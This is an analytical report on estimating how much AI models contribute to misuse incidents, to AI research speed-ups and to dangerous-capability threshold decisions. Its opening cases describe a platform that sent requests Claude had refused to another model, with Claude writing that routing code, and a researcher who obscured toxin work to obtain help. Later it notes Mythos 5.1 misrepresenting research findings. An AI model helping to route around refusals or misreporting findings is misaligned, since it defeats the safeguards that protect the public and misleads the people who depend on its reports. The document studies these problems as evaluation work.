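| 1. Virus research through an unauthorised platform | Refused to help with a grant application; later edited research documents | The platform sent refused requests to another company's model |
| 2. Virus research over several weeks | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing in thousands of messages | Safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
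| 3. Grant application for virus research | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | The laboratory already had specialist facilities |
| 4. Toxin design | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for optimising them | The stated goal was to develop medicines |
| 5. Toxin redesign for a national programme | Helped with the design work and wrote progress reports | The researcher deliberately kept descriptions vague |

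In the first case, blocking Claude may have had little effect on the research because another model was available. If that model answered a request Claude had refused, it was an actual cause of whatever the researcher did with the answer, and Claude's refusal was not. But Claude could still have contributed to research it had refused to assist, because it wrote much of the code that sent biology requests elsewhere. The developer had presented that task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. An investigator who searched only for Claude's scientific answers would miss that code.

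The second and third cases show why the number of messages is a poor measure of contribution. Anthropic read the thousands of messages in the second and judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical". In the third, a much stronger model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan within an hour, which could have been a large intellectual contribution. But scientists at a laboratory with such facilities could presumably have written an application themselves, so the model may have saved them weeks without changing whether the research went ahead.

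Anthropic's report defines uplift as how much more harm occurred with AI than would have occurred without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. Anthropic judged the second case by reading the exchanges and drawing on what it knew of the weaker models' abilities. The judgement is plausible, but Anthropic did not compare the researcher with similar scientists who lacked the model.

### What an investigator would need

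Investigators start with full logs, which let them rerun the session without the model's answers. They need logs from every model the attacker used, which usually requires companies to cooperate. In the first biology case, requests went to more than one developer, and the platform used a service that didn't keep the content of conversations. Even complete logs can be uninformative, as in the fifth case, where the researcher hid which proteins the work concerned.

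Investigators also need evidence of the attacker's skill from before the incident, such as earlier attacks, publications or failed attempts at the same task, because they can no longer infer skill from the quality of the attack. Anthropic reports that investigators can no longer reliably tell who is behind a cyber operation from its sophistication, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once required skilled teams. In a June 2026 analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, it found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated their attacks rather than in technical skill.

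The attacker's other options matter as much as their skill. Investigators should list the other models, software and colleagues the attacker could have turned to, and check whether each could and would have given the same help in time. If a rival model would have, the original model's probability of necessity may be close to zero, even while the probability that the attacker needed some AI model remains high. Investigators therefore have to state whether they are assessing one company's product or AI in general.

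Finally, investigators need success rates from people like the attacker, with and without the model. Active Site's novices are a poor comparison for the virologists in Anthropic's cases, who already had training and laboratories. A closer comparison would come from a randomised trial in which working virologists plan harmless research and graders record time as well as quality. Even a perfectly matched trial would usually give only a range for the probability of necessity.

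## Measuring AI's share in AI research

Investigators of an attack can at least look for similar people who worked without the model. AI research has no such comparison group, because the staff of the leading laboratories all use models and no comparable laboratory works without them.

Developers still want to know how much the models contribute. Faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to prepare safeguards. It could also keep accelerating, if better models speed up the work that produces still better ones. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that the process could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set one of its thresholds at a model that helps as much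 as if every researcher had gained a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

Anthropic defines its threshold by the speed of progress. It explained the current version in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
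2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Staff and models produce this progress together, and evaluators today can observe only their combined work. Staff last worked without much AI several years ago, when they had less computing power and different problems. Models still contribute little on their own, since METR understood in autumn 2026 that they could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Evaluators must therefore compare the present with the past, or measure parts of the work and infer the whole.

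### Time saved and the work that stays slow

The time AI saves on a task is a natural piece to measure, but research also includes work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s].

Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole project when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes half the work in a 100-hour project ten times faster, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster overall.

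| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | That work is 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

As long as half the work stays slow, even a perfect model can't more than double the speed of the whole.

The fraction f has to be the share of time the work took before the speed-up. In the 55-hour project, the accelerated work takes only 5 hours, or 9% of the total. An evaluator who asked staff how they spend their time now and put 9% into the formula would get an overall speed-up of 1.09.

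The formula also assumes that people do the same work as before, but they tend to do more of whatever has become faster. If a researcher uses a model to build a charting tool in an hour instead of two days, the apparent saving is nearly two days. But if the researcher would not have built the tool without the model, the model saved no time, though the tool may still be useful. Graders' estimates of how long a submission would have taken without the model have the same flaw.

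### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure than the time AI saves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a wider measure that includes this share, which is how much AI research is done by AI rather than people. Such a share, like the 80–90% in the espionage campaign, describes how much of the work AI did, but not what would have happened without it. A model could write nearly all the code for an experiment that then waits two weeks for computing power, and the result would arrive hardly any sooner than if people had written the code.

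The amount of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day into the company's software as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines doesn't measure their quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what an eightfold increase in code implies for a researcher's total output. One simple way is to suppose that code and all other work matter equally and can partly substitute for each other, so that output is the square root of their product. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. Every model Kwa tried gave more than 2, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The estimates depend heavily on that assumption. If half the new lines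 were padding, useful code would have risen only fourfold and the simple calculation would give exactly 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Asking staff and testing developers

Researchers can judge things that line counts miss, such as whether a model's suggestion saved them a week on a dead end. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Speed could rise more than value if some of the extra work is worth little. When the same question was asked for each date, they estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, but METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

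In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. Reviewing the argument, METR (2026) found the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all the work.

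METR's own research gave it reason to distrust self-reports. In a randomised trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

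Those developers used early-2025 tools on software they already understood better than any model did, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. Their tendency to misjudge their own speed is more likely to have persisted. METR tried to update the result with newer tools and more developers, and published the new data in a February progress report (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

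METR thought these figures were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those are presumably the tasks on which it helps most. Other people declined to take part. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

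A laboratory could run a trial on its own staff by withholding its best models from randomly chosen projects for a month. It would lose some progress. The trial would also understate the models' contribution, because the projects without them would still benefit from software and ideas that other teams had produced with the models. However, the estimate would not rely on staff impressions.

### From faster staff to faster progress

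Even if staff do produce twice as much, overall progress will less than double, because it also depends on computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, does the reverse calculation, from a doubling of progress to the staff speed-up needed to produce it.

Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If algorithms normally account for two thirds of the growth in capabilities, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If they account for half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

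speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With the same computing power, algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labour as time goes on. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that some Anthropic staff have informally reported.

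The match is less impressive than it looks. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, 2.8 to 5.2 times the labour would be enough initially. Staff reports are also the kind of evidence that proved so unreliable in METR's first trial.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the labour while experiment computing stays unchanged makes algorithmic progress √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. So a doubling reported in a staff survey is not evidence that Anthropic has met its threshold.

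### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, does this with internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

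The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
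| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The central estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old pace. The upper figure of about 3 and the lower figure are both judgements about what could be true. METR's staff disagreed, but most of those involved thought a doubling was likely.

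Including unreleased models changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. The two readings lead to different forecasts because a one-time jump leaves the later rate of progress unchanged.

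METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. AECI also consists largely of well-specified tasks that a program or model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

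Faster progress isn't necessarily due to AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. One such factor, according to Davidson (2026) in *Updates from METR report*, was the gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. These gains made progress easier without any increase in research effort.

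The 80% figure raises the same problem as dividing a joint result between a person and a model. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72 and everything else adds 0.18. Adding AI's part to the old rate gives a speed-up of 1.72. But without AI the current rate would be 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. METR's guess is compatible with either speed-up, and both are below 2.

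Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its assessment is still the best available, since the people who made it had seen far more than anyone else outside the company and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected much acceleration.

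Davidson concludes that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't have been as strict a limit as some economists supposed, though it could still become one later.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR also read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

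METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what the review calls the company's early warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, it again decided that it had not met the threshold.

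Mowshowitz objected strongly to that decision, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold.

In August, Anthropic argued that its best estimate was below 2 and probably too high. In September, it gave two more reasons for rating the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low: the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers, and its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. The first reason has little bearing on a threshold about speed, because a model that can't replace a single researcher could still double the pace of all of them. The second is more relevant, but a company following a steady trend can still cross a fixed threshold without any one model causing a visible break in the trend.

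Part of the dispute is about measurement. Neither an estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, nor an indicator of 1.97 is enough to tell whether the true figure is above or below 2. More data from unreleased models and a better test of messy work would help, and could also show whether dprkay's jump or METR's steeper slope better describes the past year.

Better data would not settle the rest, which depends on what the threshold means:

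- **The starting rate.** METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. By dprkay's reading of the graph, scores are now rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. If Anthropic had once sustained 18, the ratio would be 1.6. If AI was already helping during 2025, the proper starting rate could instead be lower and the ratio higher.
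- **"Observe or expect".** A company that thinks it may imminently reach a doubling hasn't observed one. Whether it expects one depends on how likely the doubling has to be, and on whether "expect" covers the coming months or only an estimate of the present.
- **The part due to AI.** If AI has to account for a doubling by itself, METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% fall short. If the total has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause, the second condition is met and the first is a close call.

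Mowshowitz had described the thresholds in the August report as serious but not literal rules. On a literal reading, the estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, so Anthropic was entitled to its decision. But an early-warning threshold loses much of its value if the company waits for such an uncertain estimate to rise by another 0.1. Anthropic could settle most of the argument over wording by publishing the starting rate in AECI points a year and stating how much of the increase AI has to cause.

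## Deciding whether a dangerous-capability threshold is crossed

After evaluators measure a model's contribution, somebody has to decide whether it calls for stronger safeguards. The size of the contribution isn't enough to decide this, because a plan may fail and do no harm despite a large contribution from the model, or may need only a small one to work.

### Why a share is not a level of risk

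Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails unless all ten are right. If a model writes nine sound steps and the person gets the tenth wrong, the model has supplied 90% of a plan that can't work. If a person writes nine sound steps but can't solve the tenth until the model explains it, the model has supplied only 10% of the plan, but its help made the plan work.

Shapley shares have the same weakness. The table compares the running example with a harder task on which every success rate is a hundred times lower.

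| | Person alone | Model alone | Both | Model's Shapley share | Extra successes per 1,000 people given the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 67% | 500 |
| Harder task | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 67% | 5 |

Dividing all the rates by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so no cut-off for the share could distinguish these two cases. The share can also fall while the danger rises. If people succeeded in 40% of attempts on their own instead of 10%, and in 90% with the model, the model's share would drop to 44%. The model would still add 50 percentage points to the success rate, and attacks would succeed more often than before.

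### Many attempts and rare successes

A small rise in the success rate can matter a lot when many people try. Suppose 1,000 people try and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 1, and the chance of at least one rises from about 10% to 63%. A trial with 100 people in each group would probably miss this increase, because about nine times in ten nobody in either group would succeed.

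Evaluators therefore often compare average scores, which change long before anyone succeeds. But the average can rise more with a model that adds no danger than with one that does. Suppose a plan needs 9 points out of 10 to work, and people without a model always score 3. One model raises everyone's score to 5. Another leaves 99 of every 100 people at 3 and raises the other person to 9. The first model raises the average by 2 points and the second by 0.06, but only the second produces a plan that works.

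If one success could kill thousands of people, evaluators should examine the best results in the assisted group most closely and ask whether the model made them possible. The best result in a small group depends heavily on luck, so it justifies more testing but doesn't settle whether the threshold is crossed.

### The rules developers have used

In 2025 Anthropic ran trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with Claude Opus 4 scored on average 2.53 times as high as people without it. A ratio like this is hard to turn into a cut-off because its maximum depends on the comparison group's score. If the scale runs from 0 to 100%, a ratio of 2.53 is possible only when the comparison group averages less than 40%. A ratio of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, is impossible once that group averages more than 20%. An easier task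 could therefore keep any model below the cut-off by raising the comparison group's average.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic considered whether each test could "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. The trial was one of about ten kinds of test. Taking them together, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level requiring its ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. This approach put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe enough.

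Anthropic stopped organising its assessments around ruling thresholds in or out when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. For Mythos Preview that April, it instead specified what result on each test it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' uplift grades, for known weapons (CB-1) | A median of at least 2 out of 4 | Median of 2 |
| Experts' uplift grades, for new weapons (CB-2) | A grade of 4 from a third of the experts, and from at least three | No grade of 4 |
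| Virology protocol | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average, with the model's help | 4.3 |
| Catastrophic scenario | One plan that owes much to the model, could credibly be carried out, and stands out from earlier models' results | None |
| Two long virology tasks | A score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Practical virology questions | At least the experts' average of 0.221 | 0.574 |
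| Designing biological sequences | An average above three quarters of 57 skilled people, then above the best of them | First level only |

Most of these figures are sensible signals, but two of them could miss a dangerous model. The protocol rule uses the average number of critical failures per protocol. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about 15% of protocols would have no critical failures when the average fell to 1.8, compared with about 0.7% at the actual average of 4.3. The first flawless protocols could therefore appear long before the average fell far enough to trigger the rule. The real results clustered more tightly than this calculation assumes, which suggests that a few obstacles stopped nearly everyone and that flawless protocols were even rarer. Anthropic also stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out. Still, the rule for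 the scenario trial suits rare successes better because it needs only one credible plan.

The rule about top grades requires at least three experts to agree. Only two of Mythos Preview's testers specialized in chemical weapons, so a model that matched the world's best chemists but not its best biologists could not have met the rule. Such a model could give crucial help in one narrow field and still earn middling grades from most of the panel.

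Amazon's rule for material uplift requires stricter evidence, because a rise in scores must be statistically significant as well as large. Gupta and colleagues set the rule in advance to keep anyone from explaining away an awkward result, and they expect its numbers will need recalibrating as models improve.

Gupta and colleagues compare the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which all tie release to thresholds but define and test them in substantially different ways. They also cite a review in which no developer's report met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Much of the published biological testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra uses knowledge questions and the simulated laboratory project, without human participants. These tests are quick enough to run before a release, but until OpenAI decides what result in the simulation would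 be concerning, it won't know when to act on the progress it measures.

### Anthropic's verdicts on CB-2

During 2026 Anthropic treated each of its Mythos models as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, but decided that none had reached CB-2, which covers new ones. It admitted that it could not be sure about CB-1, but applied the safeguards anyway because the models gave specific, useful information and saved even experts substantial time.

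The decision on CB-2 took more argument. In April the policy still defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly help" certain teams make new weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive. It rejected that reading because it would make CB-2 no higher than CB-1, and took the threshold to mean something like continuous access to a world-leading expert. That is a reasonable standard for a higher threshold, but Anthropic applied it first and revised the policy to match the following month.

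| Model | Evidence for CB-2 | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Nearly matched leading specialists at designing biological sequences | No top grades from experts, and critical shortcomings in every scenario |
| Mythos 5, June | Generalists with the model outscored specialists with it | Few new ideas and poor strategic judgement |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' work from specialists' | The same weaknesses, plus misreported research and badly calibrated technical advice |
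| Mythos 5.2, November | Faster work than with Opus 5.5, by graders' estimates | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

Mythos 5 was the closest call: Anthropic placed it near the threshold and called the verdict "much less clear" than earlier ones. The strongest evidence came from a crop disease exercise like the one Anthropic later ran with Mythos 5.1, but with six pairs of participants. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, even though two of the specialists were world-leading experts on the crop's disease or its resistance to it. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge.

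Six pairs are too few to establish that. If all six had been equally good, the generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance in one exercise out of five. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, the specialists did slightly better. Neither exercise included teams without the model.

Anthropic weighed this evidence against weaknesses that its testers found repeatedly. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and it proposed optimistic designs that reviewers had to make it revise. Anthropic also argued that models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best from them takes scientific expertise. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could help a team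 that already had expertise. Anthropic concluded that it probably could help such a team, and that it would materially improve the team's chances.

In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, testers reported that the model almost never invented citations but sometimes misrepresented what the cited papers had found. Only someone who knew the field would catch this error, so it is an obstacle to replacing experts with the model. Better prompting reduced some of the problems, but the model still lacked new ideas. Anthropic said the helpful-only version used in testing might have had worse judgement than the released model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the verdict.

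According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic again found persistent errors of judgement in Mythos 5.2, including overestimating how new a minor variation was. Graders' estimates of working time could not have supplied the cut-off that Mowshowitz asked for, because the tasks kept changing. Graders estimated that the Mythos 5 teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and that the Mythos 5.2 teams' work, in different scenarios, would have taken 15. A 30-day cut-off would therefore have flagged Mythos 5, from June, but not the stronger Mythos 5.2, from November.

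Anthropic restricted public access to models that it had placed just below the CB-2 threshold. It added filters to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, that block advanced biology requests and pass them to a weaker model. Vetted users could apply for fuller access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the November models. The CB-2 verdict therefore made less difference to most users than it appears to, but it mattered more for security. Anthropic kept its existing protections against theft, while conceding that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities.

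### Few experts and no outside check

Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold now depends on the judgement of a few people rather than on test scores, because the tests have become too easy. The models have passed most of the levels that Anthropic once considered notable, so high scores no longer distinguish a model that can replace an expert from one that can't.

The absence of top grades is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 30% of suitable chemists would give a model the top grade, meaning that they rate it as equal to a world-leading expert. A panel of three, the number that assessed Mythos 5.1, would include none of those chemists about a third of the time. Even if none of 13 experts gives the top grade, up to about a fifth of all such experts might. These figures assume that the panel is a random sample, which it never is.

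The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, which objected to this reliance on a few experts, also asked for new automated tests and questioned whether one existing test had shown the model's full ability. In that test, people had up to three hours to design biological sequences, time worth several hundred dollars at specialists' wages, while the model had about $50 of computing. Another result supports this concern, because Mythos 5.1's scores improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it more computing and the reports from eight earlier attempts.

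Anthropic replies that automated tests are necessary but can't settle the question, because they measure performance on well-defined tasks and miss the judgement that open-ended research requires. That is a reasonable argument for using experts, but not for using so few. Developers could also make expert grades more informative by mixing in work from people without the model and from known specialists. If experts couldn't tell a specialist's plan from one that a generalist wrote with the model, their grades would be direct evidence about whether the model crosses the CB-2 threshold.

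The review's most serious objection was that, as far as the public record shows, nobody outside Anthropic had checked its verdict on biology. For AI research, METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, received scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a member of staff. Anthropic disclosed nothing comparable for biology. One outside firm helped run the crop exercise and another graded the sequence designs, but people who run one test can't tell whether the company weighed all of them fairly. A reviewer with access to the unpublished results could, and SecureBio has already done this kind of work for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

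### Changing rules and small steps

Rules that developers can change after seeing results offer little protection. One of Anthropic's automated tests measures whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' safety screening. The higher of the test's two alarm levels required success against every screening method for at least one pathogen when Anthropic tested Mythos 5, but for all ten pathogens when it tested Mythos 5.1. The newer model met all the grading criteria only once, for one pathogen, so the change probably didn't affect the verdict. Anthropic also doubts that the test is meaningful and plans to drop it. Even so, a developer that makes an alarm harder to trigger should explain why and report the result under both versions.

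A fixed rule can also lead to a bad decision. On one of the long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and the stronger Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the cut-off of 0.80. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points, and reasonably kept the safeguards. The best compromise is to fix the rule before testing and let evaluators override it in writing. They should need only a plausible reason to add safeguards, but new evidence and an outside reviewer to remove them.

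Mowshowitz worries more broadly that each model improves only modestly on the last, so no release ever appears to be the one that crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's methods would reveal a sudden change in advance. Some of the rules make gradual progress easier to overlook. The scenario trial for Mythos Preview would have been notable only if its results stood out from those of earlier models, so a long series of small gains might never qualify.

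A developer can also use a comparison with an earlier model to justify lighter safeguards than the comparison supports. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same protections as the older Opus 4.8. These were lighter than the safeguards on Mythos 5, so justifying them would take evidence that Opus 5 is clearly less dangerous than Mythos 5. Anthropic later described Opus 5 as weaker than the Mythos models, although it had been the best yet at one biological design task.

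Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is a fixed level, so a model that could replace a leading specialist would cross it even if it was only slightly better than the model before it. That crossing is hard to notice when each improvement is small, so developers could repeat the same test every year and compare each new model with the oldest one they still have. Five successive gains of 30% would then appear as a 3.7-fold increase, even if no single gain was large enough to detect.

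### Judging the model's addition or the joint result

Some thresholds depend on what the model adds, and others on what people can do with its help. Anthropic used both kinds for Mythos Preview. The experts' uplift grades measured what the model added, while the limit of 1.8 critical failures applied to what people and the model produced together, regardless of what people could have done without it.

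The main argument for judging what a model adds, rather than the whole result, is that safeguards on the model can remove only what it contributes. Experts can already devise credible routes to catastrophic harm, so a threshold based on the quality of their plans would be crossed without a model's help. Anthropic gives this as its reason for relying on experts' uplift grades rather than their feasibility scores. It similarly argues that a threshold for the total pace of AI research could be crossed even if AI had contributed nothing, because a laboratory may speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers.

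The opposing argument is that the whole attack harms victims, not just one model's share of it. A threshold for how much a model adds has the same weakness as a moving baseline, since many small additions can each stay below the threshold while attackers become far more capable. The joint result is also easier to measure because it needs no comparison group.

Suppose a model raises novices' chance of success from 0 to 2% and experts' from 50% to 52%. A 10% threshold for the person and model together would flag the experts and ignore the novices. A threshold for the increase would treat the two groups alike, since both gain 2 percentage points. But if 1,000 novices and 10 experts try, the model causes on average 20 extra successes among the novices and 0.2 among the experts, so either threshold also has to account for the number of people who try.

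The joint result is still a good place to start. If people with the best available model, skilled help and enough time can't do the task, no model has yet made the attack possible, and evaluators don't need to compare results with and without the model. Anthropic uses the overall pace of AI research in this way, because if research hasn't sped up overall, AI probably hasn't sped it up much. If people can do the task with the model, evaluators need the comparison to find out whether they needed the model.

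### What to do when the result is inconclusive

Suppose evaluators decide before a trial that an uplift of 10 percentage points would cross their threshold. Two of the 40 people working without the model succeed, and five of the 40 working with it do. The measured uplift is 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 20, so the trial hasn't shown whether the model crosses the threshold.

1. **Report the range and the threshold together.** The report should give the success rates, the interval, the best individual results and the rule as it stood before the trial. It should also state how large an uplift the trial could have missed. "No significant uplift" would be true here and would mislead most readers.

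2. **Decide which mistake is worse.** A false alarm restricts legitimate users and costs the developer money. A missed threshold could contribute to a catastrophe. If an unnecessary safeguard costs C and a missed threshold costs H, the developer should act as if the model has crossed the threshold when the probability that it has is greater than

   C ÷ (C + H).

If a miss would be 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 10%. If a miss would be 99 times as bad, the developer should act when that probability is above 1%.

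3. **Estimate the probability.** If evaluators had no strong expectation beforehand, the trial puts the chance of an uplift above 10 points at roughly one in three. That is far above 10%, so the developer should apply the safeguards. Had two people succeeded in each group, the chance would be only about 2%. The developer could then release the model without them if a miss were 9 times as costly, but not if it were 99 times as costly. Expert judgements and tests of the model alone can raise or lower the estimate, provided that evaluators record how much weight they gave each one.

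4. **Allow for decisions that nobody can reverse.** A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen. For an open-weight release, an inconclusive result should therefore count as a reason to wait, and for a model worth stealing, it should count as a reason to strengthen security before the next test.

5. **Set the test that would change the decision.** With the success rates in this example, a trial would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer should keep the safeguards until a trial of that size, or equally strong evidence, puts the probability below the level chosen in the second step. It should name a date for the new test, since a precaution with no end date invites people inside the company to argue it away.
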